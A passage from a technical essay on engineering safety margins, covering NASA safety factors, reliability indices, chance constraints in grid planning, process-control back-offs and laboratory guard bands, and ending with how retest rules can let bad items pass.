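| Composite, uniform areas | Test on a separate copy | 1.4 |
| Composite, uniform areas | Test on the structure that will fly | 1.5 |
| Composite, near joints and changes in thickness | Either test | 2.0 |
| Glass on robotic spacecraft | Test | 3.0 |
| Unpressurized glass on robotic spacecraft | Analysis only | 5.0 |

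(The 2.0 applies where a failure could injure or kill someone. Otherwise the factors for uniform areas are enough.)

For composites, the higher factor applies where, according to the standard, stresses may be hard to determine by analysis. For glass, the factor rises from 3 to 5 when nobody tests the part. In both cases, NASA requires more strength when engineers know less about the structure, even if the loads are the same. This is closer to Hansson's view than to the narrow one.

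But under NASA's standard, a larger factor is not by itself enough reason to skip a strength test. Engineers working on Shuttle and space station payloads had come to treat 2.0 as the factor that made the test unnecessary. Zipay and colleagues trace this habit to several special cases, including modifications to military payloads that had already passed their tests. The standard allows metal structures to go untested only with a specific justification, such as a simple design with well-known loads. If the analysis has missed how the load travels through the structure, doubling the factor may not have added metal where it is needed.

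The second factor, against permanent deformation, also depends on how the structure is tested. If engineers test a separate copy of a metal structure up to the ultimate load and then discard it, the factor is 1.0. If they test the structure that will fly, they load it to 1.2 times the limit load, and it must remain undamaged. The factor is then 1.25, slightly above the 1.2 used in the test.

The Shuttle's large external fuel tank had a factor that varied with knowledge of the loads themselves. For steady, highly predictable loads, such as weight and constant thrust, NASA required only 1.25. For all other loads it required 1.4. When at least 75 percent of the load on a part during ascent was predictable, engineers took a weighted average of the two:

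0.75 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 1.4 = 1.29

The full factor of 1.4 applied below 75 percent. Raju and colleagues describe this rule in the same white paper where they say factors are not meant for uncertain external loads, although the size of the tank's required factor depended on that uncertainty.

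## Setting the size of a margin from uncertainty and cost

A factor of 1.5 makes the steel rod 50 percent stronger than the expected load requires, but the protection this gives depends on how much the load and strength vary. With the variation assumed so far, the 600 mm² rod fails about 0.07 percent of the time. If the load varies twice as much, the same rod fails about 1.6 percent of the time, even though its margin of safety is still zero. An engineer who wants the same risk in both cases needs a way to calculate a different factor for each.

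### The reliability index

The usual tool for sizing a margin is the reliability index from civil engineering. The 600 mm² rod can carry 150 kN on average, with a standard deviation of 12 kN (8 percent of 150). The load averages 100 kN, with a standard deviation of 10 kN. The difference between strength and load therefore averages 50 kN, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 12²) = 15.6 kN. The index is the ratio of these two numbers, 50 / 15.6 = 3.2.

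If load and strength follow normal distributions, the index can be converted into a chance of failure. That chance is 16 percent at an index of 1, 2.3 percent at 2, 0.13 percent at 3 and 0.003 percent at 4.

The designer can also run the calculation backwards, by choosing an index and solving for the factor *k* that produces it. For an index of 3, this means solving

(100*k* − 100) / √(10² + (8*k*)²) = 3,

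which gives a factor of about 1.46. The same calculation for other loads shows how much the factor depends on the variation:

| Standard deviation of the load | Index of the 600 mm² rod | Its chance of failure | Factor needed for an index of 3 | Area needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kN | 3.8 | 0.006% | 1.36 | 544 mm² |
| 10 kN | 3.2 | 0.07% | 1.46 | 585 mm² |
| 20 kN | 2.1 | 1.6% | 1.73 | 692 mm² |

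A factor of safety is also rarely the whole margin, because engineers usually apply it to cautious estimates of load and strength. *Structural Deterministic Safety Factors Selection Criteria and Verification* (Verderaime, 1992), a NASA report, compares two designs for the same part. The first uses a factor of 1.5, a load two standard deviations above average, and a material strength that at least 90 percent of samples exceed. The second uses a factor of 1.38, a load three standard deviations above average, and a strength that 99 percent of samples exceed. The second design has the higher reliability index, even though its factor is lower.

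The index is accurate only if the averages used to calculate it are accurate. Verderaime gives the example of a structure with an index of 3.72, which corresponds to one failure in 10,000. If the true average strength is 10 percent lower than the engineer thought, the index drops to 2.64 and the failure rate rises to one in 250. If instead the standard deviation of the strength is 10 percent higher, the failure rate rises to about one in 5,000.

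### Reliability-based design optimization

Once a designer can calculate the chance of failure, they can use it as the cutoff. In *reliability-based design optimization*, a computer searches for the lightest or cheapest design whose chance of failure is no higher than a stated target. The designer no longer chooses a factor of safety.

*Approximate Probabilistic Optimization Using Exact-Capacity-Approximate-Response-Distribution (ECARD)* compares the two approaches on a standard test problem. A beam 100 inches long is fixed at one end and loaded at the other by a vertical force averaging 1,000 pounds and a sideways force averaging 500 pounds. It fails if the stress gets too high or its tip moves more than about 2.25 inches. The designer chooses the beam's width and thickness.

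| | Factor of 1.5 on the loads | Target probability of 0.0027 |
|---|---|---|
| Width × thickness | 2.275 × 4.414 in | 2.620 × 3.601 in |
| Cross-section | 10.04 in² | 9.44 in² |
| Chance of too much stress | 0.00009 | 0.0023 |
| Chance of too much movement | 0.0027 | 0.0004 |
| Total chance of failure | 0.00275 | 0.0027 |

The design based on probability is 6 percent lighter than the ordinary optimum and no more likely to fail. The ordinary optimum has the same factor for both kinds of failure, but one kind is nearly 30 times as likely as the other, so some of its metal is used to prevent a failure that was already very unlikely. The factor is also the same for both forces, although the sideways one varies twice as much relative to its average. The design based on probability is wider, which helps against that force.

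This result is for a simple beam whose distributions are given in the problem. For a real structure, the probability of failure is much harder to calculate. The simplest method is to simulate the structure many times with random loads and strengths and count the failures. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, it takes about a million simulations to estimate it to within 10 percent, and each design under consideration needs its own set of simulations. Much of the research in this field is about estimating the probability with fewer simulations.

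The probability of failure also doesn't measure how bad the failure is. Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* that a load 0.01 kN above the allowed strength counts the same as one 100 kN above it, while a load 0.01 kN below counts as safe. They recommend measures that account for the size of the failure, such as the *superquantile*, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

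For the rod, an index of 3 allows the load to exceed the strength in the worst 0.13 percent of cases. A designer using the superquantile would require that the load not exceed the strength on average across those worst cases. This raises the index from 3 to 3.28 and the factor from 1.46 to 1.52. The difference is small because extreme values are rare in a normal distribution. It would be larger if a few loads were far above the rest.

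### Load and resistance factor design

Few engineers run a probability calculation for every beam. Most building codes instead have specialists do the calculations once and turn the results into a short list of factors. This is called *load and resistance factor design*. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, give its basic rule as

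φ × nominal strength ≥ sum of (γ × nominal load) over all loads.

The resistance factor φ is below 1 and reduces the strength, while each load factor γ is usually above 1 and increases a load. Less certain loads and strengths get factors further from 1. In American codes for steel buildings, φ for a member in tension is 0.90 when checking whether it will stretch permanently and 0.75 when checking whether it will break. One standard load combination multiplies the structure's weight by 1.2 and the load of people and furniture by 1.6.

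Suppose the 100 kN on the rod consists of 80 kN of structure and 20 kN of floor load. The factored load is 1.2 × 80 + 1.6 × 20 = 128 kN, so the rod must have a nominal strength of 128 / 0.9 = 142 kN. With 20 kN of structure and 80 kN of floor load, it must have a nominal strength of 169 kN. These strengths are equivalent to single factors of 1.42 and 1.69, which the designer gets without knowing any statistics. Larsen and Raju see the Space Shuttle tank's blend of 1.25 and 1.4 as a step in this direction.

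Code writers choose a code's factors by *calibration*. They set a target reliability index and adjust the factors until typical designs come close to it. The calibration for American steel buildings took seven years of research and used targets of 3.0 for members such as beams and 4.5 for the connections between them. Larsen and Raju would like aerospace engineers to calibrate their factors too, but note that NASA has no required target for reliability against structural failure.

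The targets came mostly from existing practice. The researchers assumed that buildings already standing were safe enough and cheap enough, and chose factors that would keep reliability about the same overall while making it more even across the parts of a building. Calibration therefore improves how the margin is divided among those parts, but gives engineers little evidence about whether the total margin is right.

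### Chance constraints

Operations researchers use a similar idea for decisions that they have to repeat many times a day. A *chance constraint* requires a limit to hold with at least a stated probability. If the uncertain quantity follows a normal distribution and higher values are safer, this is the same as requiring

average ≥ cutoff + *z* × standard deviation,

where *z* depends on the probability. It is 1.64 for a 5 percent risk, 2.33 for 1 percent and 3.09 for 0.1 percent. If lower values are safer, the average plus *z* standard deviations must stay below the cutoff. For the rod, the uncertain quantity is strength minus load, the cutoff is zero, and *z* is the reliability index.

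*Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett, 2012) applies this to electricity grids. Every 15 minutes to an hour, grid operators calculate the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any power line. The standard calculation treats the wind power forecast as exact. In a simulation of the Polish grid with wind supplying 2 percent of the power, the cheapest plan left six lines above their limits more than 45 percent of the time. These lines had almost no slack, so they failed about as often as the rod with no margin.

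The obvious remedy is to give every line the same safety margin. Bienstock and colleagues tried this on a model of the New England grid by planning with a 10 percent buffer on every line. With 30 percent wind power, five lines still exceeded their limits more than 5 percent of the time. The lines became safe only when the researchers cut wind power to 5 percent, and that plan cost 1,275,020. The plan with chance constraints kept wind power at 30 percent and cost 264,000. (The calculation treats wind power as free, which makes giving it up look especially expensive.)

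The chance constraint did better partly because the computer could change the standard deviation of the flow on a line as well as its average. The computer chooses which generators respond when the wind changes, and a good choice makes the flow on a vulnerable line vary less. A fixed buffer stays the same size even when the flow varies less.

The values of *z* above are for a normal distribution. If a planner knows only the average and the standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality still guarantees a limit on the risk, but for a 1 percent risk *z* rises from 2.33 to 9.95, and the rod needs a factor of 5.5 instead of 1.34. For a 0.1 percent risk, *z* is 31.6, and no rod would be thick enough, because the strength of a thicker rod also varies more. With a standard deviation of 8 percent, the rod's index can never exceed 12.5. Most of the saving from using probabilities therefore comes from assuming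 that the planner knows the shape of the distribution.

### Robust optimization

In *robust optimization*, the designer specifies a set of possible errors, without needing their distribution, and requires the design to pass for every one of them. Suppose the load on the rod never exceeds 130 kN and the strength never falls below 190 N/mm², with each limit three standard deviations from the average. The rod must then have an area of 130,000 / 190 = 684 mm², equivalent to a factor of 1.71.

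This is much more than the 585 mm² needed for an index of 3, because it assumes that the highest load acts on the weakest steel. A designer who finds this too pessimistic can choose a smaller set of errors. Bienstock and colleagues describe two common ones. A "budget" limits the total error, so if one quantity is at its worst, the others must be at their expected values. This gives 526 mm² for the rod. An ellipse excludes the corners where both errors are extreme and gives 585 mm², the same as the chance constraint with an index of 3.

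The guarantee covers only errors inside the set. Choosing the set therefore serves the same purpose as choosing a probability, and a designer who picks a set because the resulting rod is affordable still faces the question of how likely the excluded errors are. The advantage of using a set is that experts can often say how large an error could be when they can't say how likely each size is.

Designers can also combine the two methods. In one version of their grid plan, Bienstock and colleagues treat the average and variance of the wind as uncertain. They require each line to meet its chance constraint for every average and variance in a set. A larger set makes the plan less dependent on good data but more expensive.

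### Back-off in process control

A chemical plant often runs most profitably near a limit on temperature or pressure, and an automatic controller keeps it there. Engineers call the margin a *back-off*, *b*. If the original limit is *g* ≤ 0, the controller has to satisfy *g* + *b* ≤ 0. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) explains that the back-off is necessary because a plant that meets the limit on average may still be very likely to break it.

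Suppose a tank must stay below 90 °C, and its temperature varies around the setpoint with a standard deviation of 2 °C. For a 1 percent risk of exceeding the limit at any one moment, the back-off is 2.33 × 2 = 4.7 °C, so the setpoint is 85.3 °C. If the temperature has 100 independent chances to exceed the limit during a batch, then with that back-off it will do so at least once in 63 percent of batches. To keep the risk for the whole batch at 1 percent, the back-off must be 7.4 °C.

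In a real process, successive temperatures are related and errors build up over time, so there is no simple formula for the back-off. Engineers can run the controller many times in a simulation, count how often it breaks each limit, and adjust the back-off. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) allows a separate back-off for each limit at each time step and looks for the smallest values that are enough. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) starts with the back-off from Cantelli's inequality. This keeps the process much too far from its limits, so the method multiplies it by a tuned number between 0 and 1.

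Increasing the back-off can cause problems. In *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025), the controller plans ahead using a simplified model of the plant. If the back-off is too large, the intended operating point may lie outside the tightened limits, and the plant will settle somewhere else. The method does not tighten the limits on the controls, since these are usually physical. A fully open valve, for example, can't open any further, so its limit needs no back-off.

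Tuning the back-off in simulation requires less theory than the other methods, but the simulator must include the errors that occur in the real system. If the real tank has a sticking valve that the simulator lacks, the back-off will not allow for it.

### The economic size of a margin

All these methods need someone to supply an input, such as a target index, a probability or a set of errors. One way to choose it is to compare the margin's cost with what it prevents. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, notes that the international standard ISO 2394 requires structures to be suited to their use "in an economic way."

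Let *m* be the margin, *p* the shadow price of the cutoff (the performance lost for each unit of margin) and *L* the loss if the design fails. If the design fails whenever the error is larger than the margin, the expected cost is

*p* × *m* + *L* × P(error > *m*).

The first term rises as the margin grows and the second falls. The best margin is where one more unit costs as much as it saves, which means *p* = *L* × *f*(*m*), where *f* is the probability density of the error. If the error is normal with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, solving for *m* gives

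*m* = σ × √(2 ln(*L* / (2.507 × *p* × σ))).

(The 2.507 is the square root of 2π.) The number of standard deviations depends only on the loss divided by *p* × σ, where *p* × σ is the price of one standard deviation of margin.

| Loss divided by the price of one standard deviation | Best margin, in standard deviations | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.027% |
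| 10,000 | 4.1 | 0.0023% |

For the paper mill that aimed 22 points below its discharge limit, the ratio was 30, because a violation cost $30,000 and each standard deviation of margin cost $1,000 in extra treatment. If the ratio is below about 2.5, the best margin is zero, because any margin would cost more than the failures it prevented.

The margin depends much more on the size of the errors than on that of the loss. Raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 adds only about three quarters of a standard deviation to the margin. Doubling the standard deviation at a ratio of 1,000 almost doubles the margin. People who disagree strongly about how bad a failure would be can therefore still roughly agree on the margin if they agree on the errors.

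Overestimating the loss also raises the expected cost less than underestimating it does. If the true ratio is 100 but the designer uses the margin for 1,000, the expected cost is 15 percent higher than it needs to be. If the true ratio is 1,000 but the designer uses the margin for 100, it is 62 percent higher. This is a reason to lean towards the larger margin when the loss is uncertain.

We can use the same reasoning to find the loss that a traditional factor implies. For a rod 10 metres long, another kilonewton of strength takes 0.31 kg of steel. If we also allow for thicker rods varying more in strength, a factor of 1.5 is best when a failure costs as much as about 2,600 kg of rod. At $2 per kilogram, that is about $5,000, far too low if anyone is standing underneath. At the same price, the best factor for a loss of $10 million would be about 1.9. But at $50,000 a pound, the price of removing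 weight from the finished Shuttle, a factor of 1.5 implies a loss of about $280 million. This supports the engineers' practice of accepting lower factors where weight was expensive and putting more effort into controlling the loads.

The formula is unreliable when the person choosing the margin doesn't bear the loss. A builder who pays for the steel but not for the injuries will use too small an *L* and get too small a margin, even if the arithmetic is correct. A code that sets a minimum index prevents this, because the minimum applies whatever the builder thinks a failure would cost.

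### Fixed factors or calculated probabilities

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that engineers should replace the factor of safety with the probability of failure, because load and strength both vary. The factor, which is the ratio between them, is therefore a distribution, and the paper argues that no single value of it has engineering significance. The rod example supports this, since a factor of 1.5 gave failure rates from 0.006 to 1.6 percent.

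The main objection is that nobody knows these probabilities well enough. Hansson describes a problem called *distribution arbitrariness*. Engineers can usually collect enough data to see the middle of a distribution, but several different formulas will fit the middle equally well and disagree about the extremes, where failures happen. For example, here are four common distributions for the load on the rod, all with an average of 100 kN and a standard deviation of 10 kN:

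| Distribution | Above 110 kN | Above 130 kN | Above 150 kN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16% | 0.1% | 0.3 in a million |
| Gamma | 16% | 0.3% | 6 in a million |
| Lognormal | 16% | 0.4% | 19 in a million |
| Gumbel | 14% | 1.2% | 920 in a million |

Thirty measurements would not be enough to distinguish these distributions, yet the chance of a load above 150 kN differs by a factor of about 3,000. Engineers often use the Gumbel distribution for the highest of many loads, which is what the rod has to survive. With this distribution, the 600 mm² rod fails about 0.3 percent of the time instead of 0.07 percent. The error is smaller here because weak steel causes many of the failures, and it would be much larger for a rod designed to fail once in a million times. Verderaime thinks that calculated reliabilities above 99.999 or 99.9999 percent go beyond what the data and the mathematics can support.

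Even a better distribution would not account for the possibility that the whole calculation is wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they are expected to save, so the money would do more good elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway. Suppose the calculated chance of sinking is one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is wrong and the real figure is 10 percent. The overall chance of sinking is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible error in the analysis.

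This example is itself a probability calculation, so such doubts could be included in the analysis, but only by guessing at numbers like the one in a thousand. A fixed factor doesn't require anyone to make that guess, although its size reflects one. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe safety factor rules as methods for reaching a decision from incomplete data, not as definitions of what makes a decision right. On this view, the fact that nobody can derive a factor of 1.5 is no objection to it, as long as designers who follow it do well.

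Doorn and Hansson conclude that the two approaches complement each other, and that probabilistic analysis is especially useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure helps. Both uses are comparisons, and an error that affects both sides equally does little harm. Acar and colleagues found that one failure of their beam was nearly 30 times as likely as the other. Even if both probabilities are somewhat wrong, that is a good reason to move some metal, though a weaker reason to remove 6 percent of the metal.

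That last step is risky because optimizing to a target probability brings the design to a boundary again. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that when the probability constraint is active, the corresponding quantile of the load lies exactly at the failure threshold. In a teaching example from Du's *Reliability-Based Design (RBD)* (2017), a beam may have at most a 0.001 chance of each of two kinds of failure. The smallest beam that meets both limits has a calculated chance of overstress of exactly 0.001. If the calculation is as likely to be too low as too high, the beam has a one-half chance of missing its target.

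Some published designs fall on the wrong side of this boundary. For a standard problem about protecting a car against side impacts, *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) lists designs whose simulated failure probabilities are above the allowed level. In *Chance Constraints for Improving the Security of AC Optimal Power Flow* (2018), two lines in a grid plan exceeded their limits in 0.1 and 0.7 percent of cases, although the plan allowed only 0.01 percent for each line. This happened because the plan relied on simplified power flow equations.

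Missing a target probability is much less serious than missing a strength requirement. The power line that exceeded its limit 70 times as often as planned was still within it more than 99 percent of the time, while the lines in the standard plan for the Polish grid exceeded their limits almost half the time. But a designer who needs a risk of one in 10,000 can't get it by optimizing to that number. After working through the effect of errors in the averages, Verderaime recommends designing for a risk between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

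## Stricter internal thresholds and guard bands

Verderaime's advice to design for a smaller risk than the one required is an example of a stricter internal threshold. Testing laboratories routinely use such thresholds. A laboratory can't change the official limit on mercury in waste water, and its instruments are never exact, so it may choose to pass a sample only if the reading is some distance below the limit.

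### Acceptance limits and guard bands

Two international guides define the terms that laboratories use. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, reproduces a guide known as JCGM 106. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), known as ILAC-G8, comes from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories. Both use three terms:

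- The **tolerance limit** is the highest or lowest value that the item itself may have. This is the official limit.
- The **acceptance limit** is the highest or lowest *reading* with which an item passes. When it is stricter than the official limit, it is an internal threshold.
- The **guard band** is the interval between the two.

If the official limit is a maximum, then

acceptance limit = tolerance limit − guard band.

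If it is a minimum, the tester adds the guard band instead.

Suppose the official limit is a maximum of 100, and the instrument's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, which laboratories call its standard uncertainty. If an item reads exactly 100 and the tester knows nothing else about it, there is a 50 percent chance that its actual value is above the limit. At a reading of 98, the chance is 16 percent. To cap it at 5 percent, the tester needs a guard band of 1.64 standard deviations, or 3.3 units, and accepts readings only up to 96.7.

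Laboratories usually state the guard band as a multiple of the *expanded uncertainty*, *U*, which is normally twice the standard uncertainty and is therefore 4 here. Applied to this example, the common rules that ILAC lists give:

| Guard band | Highest reading accepted | Chance that an item with this reading breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% |
| 0.83 × *U* | 96.7 | 5% |
| *U* | 96 | 2.3% |
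| 1.5 × *U* | 94 | 0.13% |
| 3 × *U* | 88 | less than one in a million |

A tester can also build the guard band into the test. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, gives the example of a thread that must hold a load of 10 newtons. The laboratory's applied load has an expanded uncertainty of 0.1 newtons, so the laboratory applies 10.1 newtons. If the thread holds, there is a 2.3 percent chance that the actual load was below 10 newtons.

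Guard bands can also lie on the other side of the limit, when wrongly failing someone is the worse mistake. OIML gives the example of police using a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 percent. To be 99.9 percent sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more. A driver measured at 104 km/h is about 97 percent likely to have been speeding but doesn't get a ticket.

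Because the guard band depends on the instrument, the same item can pass in one laboratory and fail in another. Regulators often avoid this by setting one band for all laboratories. According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency adds 1.645 times a maximum permitted uncertainty to its threshold, regardless of each laboratory's own uncertainty.

### The risk for one reading and the share of all items

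*False acceptance* means passing an item that breaks the official limit, and *false rejection* means failing one that meets it. The 5 percent in the example is the chance of false acceptance for an item with a reading of exactly 96.7. Most accepted items have lower readings and a lower risk, so the share of all tested items that are wrongly accepted is usually much smaller than 5 percent. OIML calls the chance for one item the *specific risk* and the share of all tested items the *global risk*.

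The global risk depends on how many items lie near the limit. Suppose two factories make the item. In both, the actual values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, but the average is 90 in one and 96 in the other.

| Factory average | Accept readings up to | Bad items accepted (share of all tested) | Good items rejected (share of all tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 0.18% | 0.8% |
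| 90 | 96.7 | 0.012% | 6% |
| 96 | 100 | 3.5% | 6% |
| 96 | 96.7 | 0.2% | 28% |

With the same guard band and instrument, the tester wrongly accepts about 17 times as many items from the second factory as from the first.

The chance that an item with a given reading breaks the limit also depends on the factory's record. The 5 percent figure assumes that the tester knows nothing else about the item. If the tester knows that it came from the factory with an average of 90, a reading of 96.7 is probably too high, and the chance that the item breaks the limit is 0.5 percent. If it came from a factory with an average of 104, the reading is probably too low, and the chance is 15 percent. The guard band therefore doesn't guarantee the 5 percent figure for a supplier whose items mostly break the limit.

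### The price of rejecting good items

A guard band makes false acceptance rarer but false rejection more common. OIML gives the example of a machine that makes resistors, of which 90 in every 100 meet the specification. With a narrow guard band, the tester accepts 84, of which only one is bad, and rejects 16, of which 7 are good.

In another of OIML's examples, a manufacturer of ball bearings wants bad bearings that pass inspection to make up no more than 0.1 percent of production. The official limit on a bearing's wobble is 2 micrometres, the standard uncertainty of the measurement is 0.25 micrometres, and 4.2 percent of the bearings exceed the limit. To meet its target, the manufacturer needs an acceptance limit of about 1.7 micrometres. The good bearings rejected at that limit make up 7.5 percent of production and about two thirds of all rejects. (OIML describes the 7.5 percent as a share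 of the bearings that fail inspection, but by its own formula it is a share of all bearings tested.)

Better instruments reduce both kinds of mistake. If the standard uncertainty in the earlier example were 1 instead of 2, the tester could accept readings up to 98.4 with the same 5 percent cap. The factory with an average of 90 would then lose about 1.5 percent of its output to false rejections instead of 6 percent. Whether a better instrument is worth buying depends on its price and the value of the items.

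ILAC points out that the limits in many published test standards already include a guard band, so a laboratory that adds a second one rejects more good items than anyone intended.

### Three common rules compared

For limits on both sides of a target, such as a gauge that may read up to 10 units too high or too low, many laboratories use the *root-sum-square rule*:

acceptance limit = √(tolerance limit² − *U*²)

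With a tolerance limit of 10 and an expanded uncertainty of 4, the acceptance limit is √(100 − 16) = 9.2. The guard band is only 0.8, compared with 4 under the rule that subtracts *U*. Suppose 5 percent of the gauges are out of tolerance and their errors follow a normal distribution around zero:

| Rule | Accept errors up to | Bad gauges accepted | Good gauges rejected | Highest risk for one accepted gauge |
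|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard band | ±10 | 1.2% | 3% | 50% |
| Root-sum-square | ±9.2 | 0.7% | 5% | 34% |
| Guard band of *U* | ±6 | 0.03% | 22% | 2.3% |

(The second and third columns of percentages are, like the first, easiest to read together: accepted and rejected gauges are shares of all those tested, while the highest risk assumes no other information about the gauge.)

Delker (2021), in *Evaluation of Guardbanding Methods for Calibration and Product Acceptance*, compared these and other rules for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear security laboratory. When 5 percent of items were out of tolerance, the root-sum-square rule kept false acceptances near 0.6 percent over a wide range of instruments. Its false rejection rate rose from 2 percent when the tolerance was four times the expanded uncertainty to 18 percent when it was one and a half times. At the lower ratio, subtracting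 *U* gave a false rejection rate of about 50 percent. Delker recommends avoiding that rule where possible, but notes that it is the only option for a one-sided limit when the distribution of items is unknown.

This recommendation makes sense for a laboratory that cares about its average results over many instruments, but it is less convincing when each item matters by itself. A patient gains little from a low average risk if their own implant passed with a one-in-three chance of being bad. Delker's results also assume that the errors are normally distributed and unbiased.

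One of the other rules uses a formula fitted to keep false acceptances at or below 2 percent, but the formula can fail outside its intended range. Delker warns that when the tolerance is more than four times the uncertainty, the formula puts the acceptance limit *outside* the official limit, because the instrument is accurate enough to keep false acceptances within 2 percent even there. A tester following the rule would knowingly pass items whose readings fall outside the official limit.

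### Release limits for drugs

An item can also change after the test. Many drugs lose strength in storage, so a batch that only just meets the limit when it leaves the factory will soon fall below it. Manufacturers therefore use a *shelf-life limit*, which applies until the expiry date, and a stricter *release limit*, which applies when the batch leaves the factory.

*A Rational Approach for Setting and Maintaining Specifications for Biological and Biotechnology–Derived* describes how manufacturers calculate the release limit from the rate of loss, the limit that the drug must meet and the variability of the release test. For a minimum strength, a common form of the calculation is

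release limit = shelf-life limit + expected loss + *z* × √(σ²<sub>loss</sub> + σ²<sub>test</sub> / *n*),

where σ<sub>loss</sub> is the standard deviation of the error in the expected loss, σ<sub>test</sub> is that of a single test, and *n* is the number of tests that the manufacturer averages.

Suppose a tablet must contain at least 90 percent of the labelled amount of the drug for 24 months. It loses 0.15 percentage points a month, or 3.6 points in total, and the standard deviation of this total is 0.48. A single test has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the manufacturer averages two. For a 5 percent risk, *z* is 1.64, and the release limit is

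90 + 3.6 + 1.64 × √(0.48² + 1² / 2) = 95.0 percent.

Only the last 1.4 points are a guard band against error. The other 3.6 points cover the loss that the manufacturer expects in every batch by the expiry date. A manufacturer who finds 95.0 percent too strict could shorten the shelf life to 12 months, which would lower the release limit to 93.0 percent.

The calculation holds only for the storage conditions the manufacturer studied. If a hot warehouse doubles the rate of loss, a batch that really contained 95.0 percent at release will contain 87.8 percent after 24 months.

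### When producers aim at the internal threshold

A guard band creates a new cutoff, and a producer who knows where it is can aim for it. The result depends on whether the producer aims using the item's actual value or its reading.

Suppose a producer controls the actual value exactly, saves money by raising it, and loses money on every rejected item. If the producer set the value at 96.7, half of the items would fail the test. To get 95 percent accepted, the producer has to set it at 93.4. The producer keeps this gap for the same reason as the paper mills, and the guard band moves all the items further inside the official limit.

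Suppose a producer measures each item once, adjusts it by the difference between the reading and 96.7, and sells it without another test to a customer who relies on the producer's measurement. Every item now has a 5 percent chance of breaking the limit, a risk that used to apply only to the few items with readings at the edge. In the factory with an average of 90, only 0.012 percent of items were bad ones that passed, so the share is now about 400 times as high. The guard band still works as intended, since without it the producer would have aimed for 100 and half of the items would be bad.

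Aiming for the threshold makes other errors much more dangerous. Suppose the instrument also reads 3 units too low, which the guard band doesn't allow for. In the factory with an average of 90, the share of bad items that pass rises to only 0.15 percent, because few items are near the limit. For the producer who adjusts every item to a reading of 96.7, that share rises to 44 percent. Most items used to be far enough from the limit to protect customers against errors the guard band didn't cover.

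The threshold can rarely be kept secret. ILAC notes that the international standard for laboratories requires them to agree on the decision rule with the customer beforehand, unless the specification already contains it, and the customer is often the producer. Producers could also work out a secret threshold by seeing which items fail.

A regulator can instead set a target as well as a limit. Guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, asks manufacturers to formulate a drug with the aim of providing 100 percent of the labelled amount at release. A manufacturer whose release limit is 95.0 percent should therefore not aim for 95.0 percent, even though a batch at that level would pass. Inspectors can check this from the average of many batches, because a low average is much harder to explain away than one low result.

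### Testing until an item passes

A producer whose item fails often has good reason to ask for another test, because many rejected items are good. But if the producer may repeat the test until the item passes and then report only the last result, a bad item can pass on a single lucky reading. This is the same problem as choosing among many noisy estimates, except that here they are all of one item.

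Suppose an item has an actual value of 101, so it breaks the limit of 100, and each test has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2:

| Tests allowed | Chance of passing, no guard band | Chance of passing, accept up to 96.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 84% | 8% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 27% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 55% |

The guard band slows this down but doesn't prevent it. A producer with a cheap, quick test can get almost any slightly bad item accepted.

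Retesting is harmful here because it happens only after a failure. If the tester instead retested the items that passed and rejected any that then failed, as with the rods earlier, fewer bad items would get through. New York's schools had a harmful one-sided rule when they regraded only exams that scored just below the pass mark.

The remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and use all the results. Averaging four independent tests halves the standard uncertainty to 1, so the tester can accept an average of up to 98.4 with the same 5 percent cap. Compare this with allowing up to four attempts at 96.7:

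| Actual value | Passes at least one of four tests at 96.7 | Passes on the average of four tests at 98.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 96 (good) | 98% | 99% |
| 101 (bad) | 6% | 0.5% |

Averaging accepts slightly more of the good items and far fewer of the bad ones. It takes more testing because every item gets all four tests, while an item at 96 has a 64 percent chance of passing on its first attempt. Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that all four tests share, such as one caused by a badly calibrated instrument.

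The rule also has to cover discarded results. A tester who throws out every failing result as a mistake and tests again is still testing until the item passes. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard *Guidelines for Decision Rules* (2002) requires a decision rule to address both repeated measurements and the rejection of data. A sensible rule lets the tester discard a reading only for an identifiable cause, such as a leaking sample container, and applies the same standard to passing results.

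Some rules make retesting an official outcome. In one of UKAS's illustrations, a pressure of up to 120 kilopascals passes, one above 130 fails, and anything in between means "Retest". The expanded uncertainty may be at most 2 kilopascals. The illustration doesn't limit the number of retests, and without a limit the rule would be very weak. With the largest permitted uncertainty, an item at 121 kilopascals has a 16 percent chance of passing each test and practically no chance of reading above 130, so it would be retested until it passed.

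## Design margins as reserves, and how margins get used up

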